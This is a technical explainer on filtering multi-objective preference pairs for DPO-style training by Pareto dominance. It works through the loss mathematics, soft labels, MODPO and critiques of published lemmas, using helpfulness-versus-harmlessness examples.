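# Filtering preference pairs by Pareto dominance, and writing new responses that resolve conflicts between objectives

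## What is a conflicting preference pair, and when does one response dominate another?

Preference training adjusts a language model so that its answers come closer to what people want. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, the model learns from comparisons in which an annotator, who may be a person or another language model, judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The prompt and the two responses make up a preference pair, with the preferred response labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

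A single preference label can't show that a response is better in one respect and worse in another. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to synthesise methamphetamine. An accurate and thorough answer counts as both helpful and extremely harmful, while a flat refusal counts as neither. Many datasets therefore score responses separately on several objectives, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness or verbosity. Anyone who trains on them has to decide what to do with pairs in which each response is better on a different objective.

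Two remedies for conflicting preference pairs change the training data but not the training algorithm. One is to keep a pair only if the chosen response is at least as good as the rejected one on every objective. The other is to add new responses, sampled or written for the purpose, that are better than both responses in a conflicting pair. Both rely on dominance, a concept that goes back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

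### How a model learns from pairs

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a number, and then adjust the language model by trial and error so that its responses earn higher numbers. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry assumption about how annotators choose:

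$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the responses and *r* is the reward. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. Because these probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. This kind of reward can therefore rank responses to the same prompt, but it can't be used to compare responses to different prompts.

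The reinforcement learning step maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally a copy of the language model taken after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the language model and the reference model. It keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the language model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

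Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution. The best model gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

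$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where π is the best model, π_ref the reference model and *Z*(*x*) the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, and so it cancels as soon as one reward is subtracted from another. What remains is a loss that involves only the model in training, π_θ, and the reference model:

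$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The chosen response is *y_w* and the rejected one is *y_l*, and the average runs over the pairs in the dataset. *r̂* is the implicit reward of a response, which is β times the change in the response's log-probability relative to the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the penalty still enters through the reference model.

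At the start of training, the trained model and the reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. If β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the implicit rewards differ by 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31. With β = 0.5, a change of 1 in each direction would give the same loss, which is why a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order.

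The loss takes only one label per pair, so it cannot account for a second objective or for how much better the chosen response was.

### Conflict and dominance

With several objectives, one pair of responses yields several preference pairs. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, describe the usual construction, which labels the higher-scoring response as chosen for each objective and drops ties. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, define a preference conflict as a pair whose labels differ between at least two objectives, so one objective that differs from all the others is enough.

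Dominance is the opposite case, and it comes in two strengths:

- A response *Pareto-dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one.
- A response *strictly dominates* another if it scores higher on every objective, with no ties.

*Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses the strict version of dominance. A pair satisfies its condition, reward consistency, if the chosen response has a higher reward than the rejected one on all *k* objectives. A dominance filter keeps the pairs that pass such a test and drops the rest. A pair also fails if the rejected response dominates the chosen one, even though the objectives do not conflict. This reversal can happen when the label and the scores come from different annotators.

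The appendix to Xu and colleagues' paper illustrates the filter with a prompt that asks whether people should be allowed to marry their siblings. Response A says no, explains the genetic risk to children and notes that most jurisdictions forbid such marriages. Response B says that some cultures practised sibling marriage and that most modern societies recommend looking outside the family. Response C says only that sibling marriage is not generally advisable. The scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are (0.6, 0.9) for A, (0.5, 0.8) for B and (0.4, 1.0) for C.

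| Pair | More helpful | More harmless | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | A strictly dominates B; the filter keeps the pair with A as chosen |
| A and C | A | C | Conflict; the filter drops the pair |
| B and C | B | C | Conflict; the filter drops the pair |

Filtering keeps only one of the three pairs. Training on it pushes the model towards an answer that is both safer and more useful. Both pairs containing C are removed because C is the safest response but the least informative, so the model gets no training signal about C.

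If B's harmlessness rises from 0.8 to 0.9, equal to A's, A still Pareto-dominates B because it is more helpful and no more harmful, but it no longer strictly dominates B. A filter that uses Pareto dominance keeps the pair. One that uses reward consistency drops it, leaving the prompt with no pairs in the training data because the other two still conflict.

The two definitions pick practically the same pairs when the scores come from a reward model, because its decimal scores almost never tie. Ties are common when annotators rate responses in whole points on a five-point scale, and the strict rule can then discard many pairs that contain no conflict.

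### Weights, fronts and steerability

A developer who does not want to discard anything can settle a conflict by deciding how much each objective counts. A preference weight *w* does this. If helpfulness gets the share *w* and harmlessness the share 1 − *w*, the combined scores of the three original responses are:

- A: 0.6*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.3*w*
- B: 0.5*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
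- C: 0.4*w* + 1.0(1 − *w*) = 1.0 − 0.6*w*

A leads B by 0.1 whatever the weight. In general, a strictly dominant response wins under every weighting, so you can label the pair without knowing the weight. (With the tie introduced above, A's lead over B shrinks to 0.1*w*, which is zero when harmlessness gets all the weight.) The right label for a conflicting pair depends on how much weight a person gives each objective. C beats A when the weight on helpfulness is below one third and loses when it is above. Against B, C wins below two thirds and loses above.

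The Pareto front of a set consists of the members that no other member dominates. Among the three responses, these are A and C. Whole models can be compared in the same way, using each model's average score on each objective over many prompts. No other attainable model beats a model on the front on one objective without losing to it on another. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that the true front is unknown in real applications, because better data, a better algorithm or a better starting model could always push it outwards, so any front in a published chart is relative to some training procedure.

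In experiments, researchers approximate the front by producing one model, or one setting of a model, for each of several weights and plotting the average scores. Li and colleagues, for instance, use the weights 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It is easy to confuse quality, shown by how far out the points lie, with steerability, shown by how far apart they lie. Steerability is the range of results a user can reach by changing the weight. Suppose one family of models averages between 2 and 8 on helpfulness as the weight changes, and a second family averages between 6 and 7. The second may have the better front within that narrower range and still be of little use to someone who wants a very cautious or very forthcoming model.

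### Two meanings of "Pareto-optimal"

Li and colleagues' method, SIPO, has a model generate responses meant to resolve conflicts. Their paper calls such a response "Pareto-optimal" if it scores higher than both responses in the original pair on every objective. In standard usage, a response is Pareto-optimal only if no possible response dominates it, which is a much stronger condition.

In the sibling example, a new response must exceed the better of A and C on each objective to beat both, which means helpfulness above 0.6 and harmlessness above 1.0. If the scale ends at 1.0, no such response can exist. A response D at (0.7, 1.0) would Pareto-dominate both A and C, but its tie with C on harmlessness would disqualify it under the strict definition. If C's harmlessness were 0.95 instead, D would qualify as "Pareto-optimal" in SIPO's sense. But a further response at (0.8, 1.0) would dominate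 D, so D need not be optimal in the standard sense.

The converse also fails. The most helpful answer anyone could write to a dangerous question is Pareto-optimal in the standard sense, however harmful it is, because no other response matches it on helpfulness. But it would score worse than a refusal on harmlessness, so it could not resolve a conflict between the refusal and some other answer. SIPO only needs a response that dominates both responses in a given pair. Given scores, a program can check this with two comparisons per objective, whereas no one can check whether a response is optimal among all possible responses.

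### Where the scores come from

Five datasets recur in this research. They differ in what was scored and who scored it, and both differences affect the results of a dominance filter.

For *HelpSteer* (2023), Wang, Dong and colleagues collected 10,459 prompts with four model responses each, and kept 37,120 responses after quality checks. About 200 human annotators in the United States rated each response individually, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses the same five attributes, but has 10,681 prompts with two responses each and at least three annotators per response. Neither dataset has harmlessness scores, so a study that filters them for harmlessness has to get those scores from a reward model.

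How often pairs conflict also depends on which objectives are chosen. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings correlate strongly with correctness (0.94) but hardly at all with verbosity (0.06). Conflicts between helpfulness and correctness should therefore be few, with many more when verbosity is included.

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 instructions, obtained four completions for each from a pool of 17 models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 score every completion from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

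The other two datasets concern safety. BeaverTails contains answers by a small open model, Alpaca-7B, to prompts designed to provoke harmful output. More than 70 crowdworkers ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Ji and colleagues report that the crowdworkers agreed on only about 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness comparisons, so some of the conflicts in BeaverTails are probably label noise rather than real conflicts between the two qualities.

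Its successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons, which humans and AI labelled jointly. It has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it also includes comparisons in which the annotator weighs the two against each other and gives a single verdict.

### Serving many weights

Four common ways of using DPO serve users who want different weights on the objectives. They differ in when they apply the weights.

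The most direct method is a weighted DPO loss. The developer computes one DPO loss from the helpfulness labels and another from the harmlessness labels, multiplies each by its weight, and trains on the sum. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, treat this as a baseline and propose multi-objective DPO (MODPO). MODPO trains on the labels for one objective and adds to the DPO loss a margin based on how the two responses score on the other objectives. In theory, it produces the same model as reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. Both methods require another training run for every new weighting.

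DPO soups avoid that problem. The developer trains one DPO model per objective, then averages the models' parameters in proportion to the objectives' weights. The idea comes from Rame and colleagues, who did this with models trained by reinforcement learning. They found that the averaged model performs well if the models being averaged all start from the same pretrained model, which keeps their parameters close together.

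Multi-objective decoding (MOD), introduced in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also trains one model per objective, but it keeps the models separate and combines their predictions while generating the answer. At each step, MOD takes the probability each model gives a possible next token, raises it to the power of that model's weight, and multiplies the results. It then chooses the token with the highest product. Suppose a helpful model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, while a harmless model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.5 on each model, the products are 0.28 for "Sure" and 0.42 for "Sorry", so the answer begins with "Sorry". With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the products are 0.53 and 0.27, so it begins with "Sure".

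For two objectives and six weightings, the weighted loss and MODPO each require training about six language models, while soups and MOD each require two. MOD has to keep all its models in memory when generating a response, but it can combine models of different sizes as long as they split text into the same tokens. Soups average the models' parameters, so they require identical architectures.

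## What does a conflicting pair teach a model during training?

Take the two answers about sibling marriage of which A is more helpful and C more harmless. Suppose a developer trains on this pair with the weighted DPO loss, giving helpfulness the weight *w*. Let *m* be the DPO margin, meaning the implicit reward of A minus that of C. It starts at zero, rises as training moves the model towards A, and falls as training moves it towards C. The helpfulness label makes A the chosen response and contributes −log σ(*m*) to the loss. The harmlessness label makes C the chosen response and contributes −log σ(−*m*). The weighted loss on the pair is

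$$L(m) = -w \log \sigma(m) - (1-w)\log \sigma(-m)$$

The first term keeps falling as *m* increases and the second keeps falling as *m* decreases, so neither has a minimum, and a model trained on either label alone would keep moving in one direction. The sum of the two terms does have a minimum.

### The pair acts as a soft label

The slope of the first loss is −(1 − σ(*m*)) and the slope of the second is σ(*m*). Weighting and adding them gives

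$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -w\,(1-\sigma(m)) + (1-w)\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(m) - w$$

The slope is zero where σ(*m*) = *w*, which means *m* = log(*w*/(1 − *w*)). The second derivative, σ(*m*)(1 − σ(*m*)), is always positive, so this is the only minimum. The minimizing margin is zero for *w* = 0.5, about 0.85 for *w* = 0.7, and about 2.2 for *w* = 0.9.

A conflicting pair therefore works as a soft label. It trains the model to prefer A with probability *w*, whereas an ordinary pair trains it to prefer A with certainty. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) discusses the same loss, under the name conservative DPO, for annotators who disagree. There, the estimated share of annotators who prefer the first response replaces *w*. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) uses the loss for reward margins. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization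 under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives a more general formula that allows any mix of labels and any weights. With one label each way, the target margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the weights, so each doubling of the ratio adds 0.69.

The probability σ(*m*) describes the model's implied preference between the two responses, not the probability that it writes A. If β = 0.1, a margin of 0.85 means that the ratio of A's probability to C's has grown about 4,800-fold since the start of training. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because a whole response's probability is tiny, the product of many token probabilities. A margin of zero means that the ratio is the same as in the reference model. At equal weights, a conflicting pair therefore has no effect on the first update, but it later pulls the margin back toward zero if other pairs move it away.

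### The two losses are not negatives of each other

Li and colleagues use this weighted loss to explain why conflicts do damage. They state that on a conflicting pair the two losses are opposite, L₁ = −L₂, and so pull the optimisation in opposing directions. The losses do pull in opposing directions, but neither is the negative of the other, because both are positive at every margin. They are related by L₂ = L₁ + *m*, and their sum is never below 2 log 2, about 1.39, whereas exact negatives would sum to zero.

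| Margin *m* | σ(*m*) | Helpfulness loss L₁ | Harmlessness loss L₂ | Slope of L₁ | Slope of L₂ | Weighted slope at *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.13 | −0.88 | +0.12 | −0.58 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | −0.30 | +0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 | −0.12 | +0.88 | +0.18 |

The slopes always have opposite signs, but they are equal in size only at *m* = 0. Elsewhere, the objective the model currently goes against pulls harder. At a margin of 2, harmlessness pulls about 7.4 times as hard as helpfulness, and this imbalance stops the margin from growing without bound. However, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that reversing a label exactly negates tanh(*m*/2), a measure of agreement between model and label that runs from −1 to 1.

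The slip matters because it changes the predicted behaviour. If L₁ equalled −L₂, the weighted loss at *w* = 0.7 would be 0.4 L₁. The pair would then be an ordinary helpfulness pair with a smaller weight, and the margin would grow without limit. At *w* = 0.5, the loss would be zero everywhere and the pair would have no effect at any stage of training.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes a loss that does ignore evenly split pairs. It multiplies the margin by 2*p* − 1 before applying σ, where *p* is the soft label, so the gradient is always zero at *p* = 0.5. The paper argues that conservative DPO makes needless updates on evenly split pairs, and that fitting soft labels accurately is not the same as generating good responses. It illustrates this with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions, a reward that is linear in the action's number, and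 training data clustered around actions 20 and 70. Conservative DPO reproduced the data so closely that its most likely action lay in a low-reward region, while ordinary DPO and the new loss both put probability on high-reward actions. In the paper's language-model experiments, conservative DPO also did poorly when most of the labels indicated only modest confidence.

That is some evidence that a dataset full of soft labels trains a weaker model, and the arithmetic for conflicting pairs supports this. At the start of training, a conflicting pair at *w* = 0.7 pulls with a strength of 0.2, against 0.5 for a pair on which the objectives agree. Its loss can fall only from 0.69 to 0.61, while the loss on the other pair can approach zero. Li and colleagues may well be right that conflicting pairs do harm, which they also tested by varying the share of conflicts in the training data. But the harm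 comes from pairs that dilute the training signal and stop pulling early, not from two labels that cancel at every margin.

They extend the argument to methods that combine separately trained models, such as DPO soups and MOD. Each model trains on the labels of only one objective, so none trains on soft labels. Suppose the helpful model reaches a margin of +5 on the pair and the harmless model reaches −5. Weighting their log-probabilities by *w* and 1 − *w* gives a combined margin of roughly 5*w* − 5(1 − *w*), which is 2 at *w* = 0.7 and zero at *w* = 0.5. (For soups, this also requires the margin to change roughly in proportion to the parameters.) If both objectives preferred the same response, both models would reach +5 and so would the combination. The conflict still reduces the combined margin, but the limit of 0.85 no longer applies.

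### What the labels leave out

The soft label doesn't reflect how much better either response is, so every conflicting pair has the same target margin, log(*w*/(1 − *w*)), whether the more helpful answer is slightly or much more harmful.

In the sibling example, with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, the combined scores are 0.72 for A, 0.64 for C and 0.62 for B, so the model should prefer C to B. But B is more helpful than C and helpfulness has the larger weight, so the weighted loss on that pair alone trains the model to prefer B with a probability of 60%.

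Training on all three pairs together corrects the mistake. If the model can set the three implicit rewards freely, the total loss is lowest when it prefers A to B with a probability of about 82%, A to C with 78%, and C to B with 58%. B loses to A on both objectives, which lowers B's implicit reward below C's. The resulting order, A, C, B, matches the combined scores. In this example, the learned order even changes at the same weights as the order of the combined scores, one third and two thirds. This happens only because the scores on each objective are evenly spaced, since the labels record the order of the responses but not the distances between them.

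### How MODPO uses the size of the gap

Zhou and colleagues' MODPO does take the distances into account. Its derivation starts from the margin that a model trained on the weighted reward ought to have. Call the reward gaps between the two responses Δ₁ for helpfulness and Δ₂ for harmlessness. The right margin is then *m* = *w*Δ₁ + (1 − *w*)Δ₂, and solving for the helpfulness gap gives Δ₁ = (*m* − (1 − *w*)Δ₂)/*w*. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, helpfulness labels depend on Δ₁ alone. The developer can therefore train on those labels and put the expression for Δ₁ in the place where DPO has its margin:

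$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{m - (1-w)\,\Delta_2}{w}\right)\right]$$

Here *m* and Δ₂ both compare the response labelled more helpful with the other one, and Δ₂ comes from a reward model trained beforehand. With more than two objectives, the sum of the other objectives' weighted gaps replaces (1 − *w*)Δ₂. As Tsoi and Dönmez note, flipping the sign of the Δ₂ term reverses the direction in which training pushes the second objective, so a developer could switch from favouring long answers to favouring short ones without relabelling anything.

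In the example at *w* = 0.6, MODPO's target margins are 0.08 for A over C and −0.02 for B over C. With the weighted loss, both targets would be 0.41. The MODPO targets apply when helpfulness labels vary as Bradley-Terry predicts, with the less helpful response sometimes winning. If the dataset holds a single fixed label for a pair and nothing else constrains *m*, the loss keeps falling as *m* grows, as in DPO.

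An appendix to Zhou and colleagues' paper contains a striking special case. A developer who has reward scores but no preference labels can assign the labels at random and put the whole reward gap Δ into the margin term. Since each response is chosen half the time, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac12 \log\sigma(m-\Delta) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$$

This is the loss on a conflicting pair at equal weights, shifted by Δ, and its minimum is at *m* = Δ. Contradictory labels are therefore not harmful in themselves. Given the size of the gap, a model can learn the exact reward difference even from pairs whose labels contradict each other completely. Zhou and colleagues used this method to train on relevance, factuality and completeness, for which they had scores but no preference labels.

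### Lemma 1: when does a second objective add weight to a pair?

Xu and colleagues use the gradient of this loss to justify keeping only reward-consistent pairs. Their Lemma 1 covers MODPO and SPO, which aligns a model to one objective after another with a similar margin term. Let G₁ be the gradient from the first objective, G₁₊₂ the gradient from both, and ΔG₂ = G₁₊₂ − G₁ the part that the second objective adds. By the lemma, G₁ · ΔG₂ ≥ 0, meaning that the second part does not oppose the first, if and only if the pair is reward-consistent.

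The proof differentiates the loss. Write *w*₁ and *w*₂ for the weights and *v* for ∇log π(*y_w*) − ∇log π(*y_l*), the direction in parameter space that raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. Since the derivative of log σ(*z*) is 1 − σ(*z*) = σ(−*z*), the gradient on one pair is

$$G_{1+2} = -\frac{\beta}{w_1}\,\sigma\left(\frac{-m + w_2\Delta_2}{w_1}\right) v$$

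Setting Δ₂ to zero gives G₁. The dot product is then

$$G_1\cdot\Delta G_2 = \frac{\beta^2}{w_1^2}\,\sigma\left(\frac{-m}{w_1}\right)\left[\sigma\left(\frac{-m+w_2\Delta_2}{w_1}\right)-\sigma\left(\frac{-m}{w_1}\right)\right]\lVert v\rVert^2$$

Everything outside the square bracket is positive. Because σ is increasing, the bracket has the same sign as Δ₂. The first objective prefers *y_w* by construction, so the pair is reward-consistent when Δ₂ is positive and conflicting when Δ₂ is negative.

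If the responses tie on the second objective, the dot product is zero, so the pair meets the lemma's condition even though reward consistency rules out ties. The lemma also holds only if G₁ keeps the factor 1/*w*₁. A conflicting pair can have more weight in MODPO than in plain DPO, which lacks that factor. With equal objective weights, *m* = 0 and Δ₂ = −1, plain DPO multiplies β*v* by 0.50 and MODPO by 0.54.

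With those repairs the lemma is correct, but it shows a weaker effect than the word "conflict" suggests. The factor σ(·) lies between 0 and 1, so the update always moves the model towards the response chosen under the first objective, whichever response is better on the second. At the start of training with equal weights, the factor is 0.73 if Δ₂ = 1, 0.50 if Δ₂ = 0, 0.27 if Δ₂ = −1 and 0.007 if Δ₂ = −5. The second objective therefore changes only the pair's weight, and a severe conflict reduces that weight almost to zero. MODPO thus already downweights conflicting pairs by degrees, whereas a dominance filter removes them entirely. Under the plain weighted loss, by contrast, the factor σ(*m*) − *w* changes sign when the margin passes its target, so the second objective can reverse an update.

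The margin term cannot change the direction of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the parameters being trained. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) treats such terms in general as a constant offset inside the loss. R-DPO, a variant of DPO, puts its correction for the difference in length between the two responses in the same place.

Xu and colleagues then extend the result to three objectives and claim that the gradient grows only when the pair is reward-consistent. (Their printed formula has σ(*z*) where the derivation gives 1 − σ(*z*), apparently a slip.) The claim fails in a simple case. Suppose all three weights are equal, and the chosen response leads by 2 on the second objective and trails by 1 on the third. The two gaps enter the loss only as a weighted sum, which here has the same effect as a single gap of +1. At the start of training, the factor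 rises from 0.50 to 0.73, even though the rejected response scores higher on the third objective.

A reward-consistent pair always gains weight, so the claim holds in one direction. But a pair that leads by 0.1 on both additional objectives gets a weight of only 0.55, less than the inconsistent pair. With three or more objectives, the gradient depends on the weighted sum of the gaps, which can be large and positive even when the pair fails the consistency test.

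### All objectives share one direction

The direction *v* doesn't depend on the objective at all. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, make this explicit for DPO. They give the two responses a fixed order and write *q* for the model's probability of preferring the first, and *Y* for an objective's label, which is 1 if the objective prefers the first response and 0 if it prefers the second. The gradient is

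$$\nabla \ell = (q - Y)\,\nabla m$$

The vector ∇*m* is the same for every objective, and only the number *q* − *Y* differs. So on a single pair, the gradients of any number of objectives lie along one line and can differ only in direction and length.

This limits what a better training algorithm can do with one conflicting pair. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, call a setting of the parameters Pareto-critical if no small change would lower every objective's loss. Equivalently, some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero. On a conflicting pair, averaging the two gradients with weights σ(*m*) and 1 − σ(*m*) always gives zero, so every setting is Pareto-critical. Each margin *m* also minimizes the weighted loss for the preference weight *w* = σ(*m*). Changing the margin lowers one objective's loss and raises the other's.

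With several conflicting pairs, a model can sometimes improve on both objectives at once. Suppose its margin is +2 on one pair and −2 on another, and the first response is more helpful in both. Each objective's total loss is 0.13 + 2.13, or about 2.25. If both margins move to zero, each total drops to 1.39. Both objectives gain because the model had favoured the more helpful response in one pair and the less helpful one in the other. Chen and colleagues' algorithm looks for such improvements across a batch of pairs. It starts from the weighted gradient and shifts it towards a direction that helps the objective making the least progress, while capping each objective's share of the correction at the weight the user gave it.

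Vu and colleagues also argue that filtering out conflicts removes exactly the pairs on which the model is sure to receive a non-zero expected update. A model can't agree with both objectives on a conflicting pair. If one objective prefers the first response with a probability of at least 0.5 + δ and another with a probability of at most 0.5 − δ, then at least one of the residuals, the gaps between those probabilities and *q*, must be δ or larger. By contrast, all the residuals can be zero once the model has learned a pair without conflict.

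That holds for each objective's label separately, but not for their weighted sum. At *q* = 0.7, the residuals for hard labels are −0.3 for helpfulness and +0.7 for harmlessness. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, these sum to zero and the model stops learning from the pair. The argument applies better to Vu and colleagues' method, which collects labels one objective at a time and so may train on only one of two conflicting labels. In their experiments, average reward fell when they excluded conflicting pairs.

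### From one pair's gradient to a trained model

Xu and colleagues claim in their abstract that reward consistency ensures improvement on all objectives during optimisation. The lemma can't support that claim because it describes only one update on one pair, while a developer cares about the average score of the model's answers after thousands of updates.

DPO controls only the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. An update raises the first and lowers the second only if their gradients, *g_w* and *g_l*, do not overlap too much. A small step along *g_w* − *g_l* changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to ‖*g_w*‖² − *g_w*·*g_l*, and the rejected one's in proportion to *g_w*·*g_l* − ‖*g_l*‖². If ‖*g_w*‖² = 1, ‖*g_l*‖² = 4 and *g_w*·*g_l* = 1.5, the changes are −0.5 and −2.5. The margin grows by 2 and the loss falls, but both responses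 become less likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement and finds it in margin-based losses generally. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell on test prompts as well as in training.

The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than both responses in the pair. Suppose a model answers the sibling question with A 30% of the time, with B 60% of the time, and with a bad answer, which scores 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the remaining 10%. The pair of A and B is reward-consistent. If training changes these shares to 25%, 5% and 70%, the ratio of A's probability to B's rises tenfold, and with β = 0.1 the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.58. But average helpfulness drops from 0.49 to about 0.25, and average harmlessness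 from 0.77 to about 0.41.

The shares in that example are invented, but *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes the same effect in a real model. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse unsafe prompts lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. A filter that compares only the two responses in a pair cannot screen for this effect.

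There is a condition under which reward consistency would deliver what the abstract promises, at least for a first small step. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, estimate how one DPO update changes the expected score of a model's responses. At the start of training their estimate is proportional to

$$s_w\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\right) + s_l\left(g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\right)$$

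where *s_w* and *s_l* are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. If the two gradients are about equally long and nearly perpendicular, the expression reduces to a positive constant times *s_w* − *s_l*. Applied to each objective in turn, it then predicts that a reward-consistent pair improves them all.

Jin and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that different responses to one prompt have dissimilar gradients in large models. But the work on entanglement found that these gradients can overlap heavily for language data. The overlap is probably greater when two responses share most of their wording. The estimate also uses only the two responses in the pair, so it doesn't account for probability that moves to a third.

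Updates also carry over from one prompt to another, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. For example, two answers to a cooking question may both be harmless, with the more detailed one scoring slightly higher on both objectives. Training on that pair may make the model more likely to give detail everywhere, including when someone asks how to make a weapon.

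## How does the filter work, and what does training on the surviving pairs alone achieve?

Xu and colleagues' lemma describes a single update, so the case for a dominance filter has to rest on how models turn out when they train on filtered data. The filter itself takes three steps:

1. Score both responses in each pair on every objective.
2. For each objective, subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score.
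3. Keep the pair if the chosen response dominates the rejected one, under either the strict or the Pareto rule. Otherwise drop it.

The developer then runs ordinary DPO on whatever is left.

Usually the dataset already supplies one of the comparisons. If annotators picked the more helpful response in each pair, only the harmlessness scores are missing. Xu and colleagues get these from the implicit reward of a model they trained with DPO on harmlessness pairs. Suppose training raised the log-probability of the chosen response from −210 to −204, and that of the rejected response from −180 to −179. The chosen response gained 6 and the rejected one gained 1, so the filter keeps the pair. If the rejected response had gained 8, the filter would remove the pair. The filter uses only the sign of the difference between the two gains, so the value of β, which scales both, doesn't matter.

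### Choices that change which pairs survive

Unless ratings often tie, the choice between strict and Pareto dominance matters less than whether the scores come from people or a reward model. Human ratings cover only the objectives that annotators rated, while a reward model can score any objective it was trained for but introduces its own errors.

Xu and colleagues argue that these mistakes do little damage because a small error in a score rarely changes which response comes out ahead, but this holds only when the gap between the scores is wide. If the error in a gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, a true gap of 0.5 gets the wrong sign about 5% of the time, and a true gap of 0.1 about 37% of the time. In their test, four scorers led to similar models, with harmless rates between 83.07% and 86.65% and helpful win rates between 61.61% and 63.47%. But that test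 used RCS, their method of sampling new responses, which picks the consistent pair with the widest helpfulness gap for each prompt. A filter on existing pairs is limited to the gaps those pairs already have.

A minimum margin removes pairs with close scores. Pairs of bad answers can still pass, since a poor response can dominate a worse one, so a developer can also set a floor on the chosen response's score. Xu and colleagues tried both on RCS pairs with a 3-billion-parameter model. Without a margin or floor, the method gave a harmless rate of 80.76% and a helpful win rate of 61.98%. A minimum margin of 0.2 gave 82.11% and 62.36%, and a floor of 0.5 gave 79.03% and 62.61%. These differences are small enough to be noise.

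A developer can also enforce dominance on only some of the objectives. Xu and colleagues did this while training a model for truthfulness after it had already learned harmlessness and helpfulness, again with RCS pairs:

| Objectives on which the chosen response must win | Harmless rate (%) | Helpful win rate (%) | Truthfulness score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 62.11 | 76.14 | 68.07 |
| Truthfulness and harmlessness | 72.30 | 72.90 | 68.05 |
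| Truthfulness and helpfulness | 55.19 | 77.90 | 68.19 |

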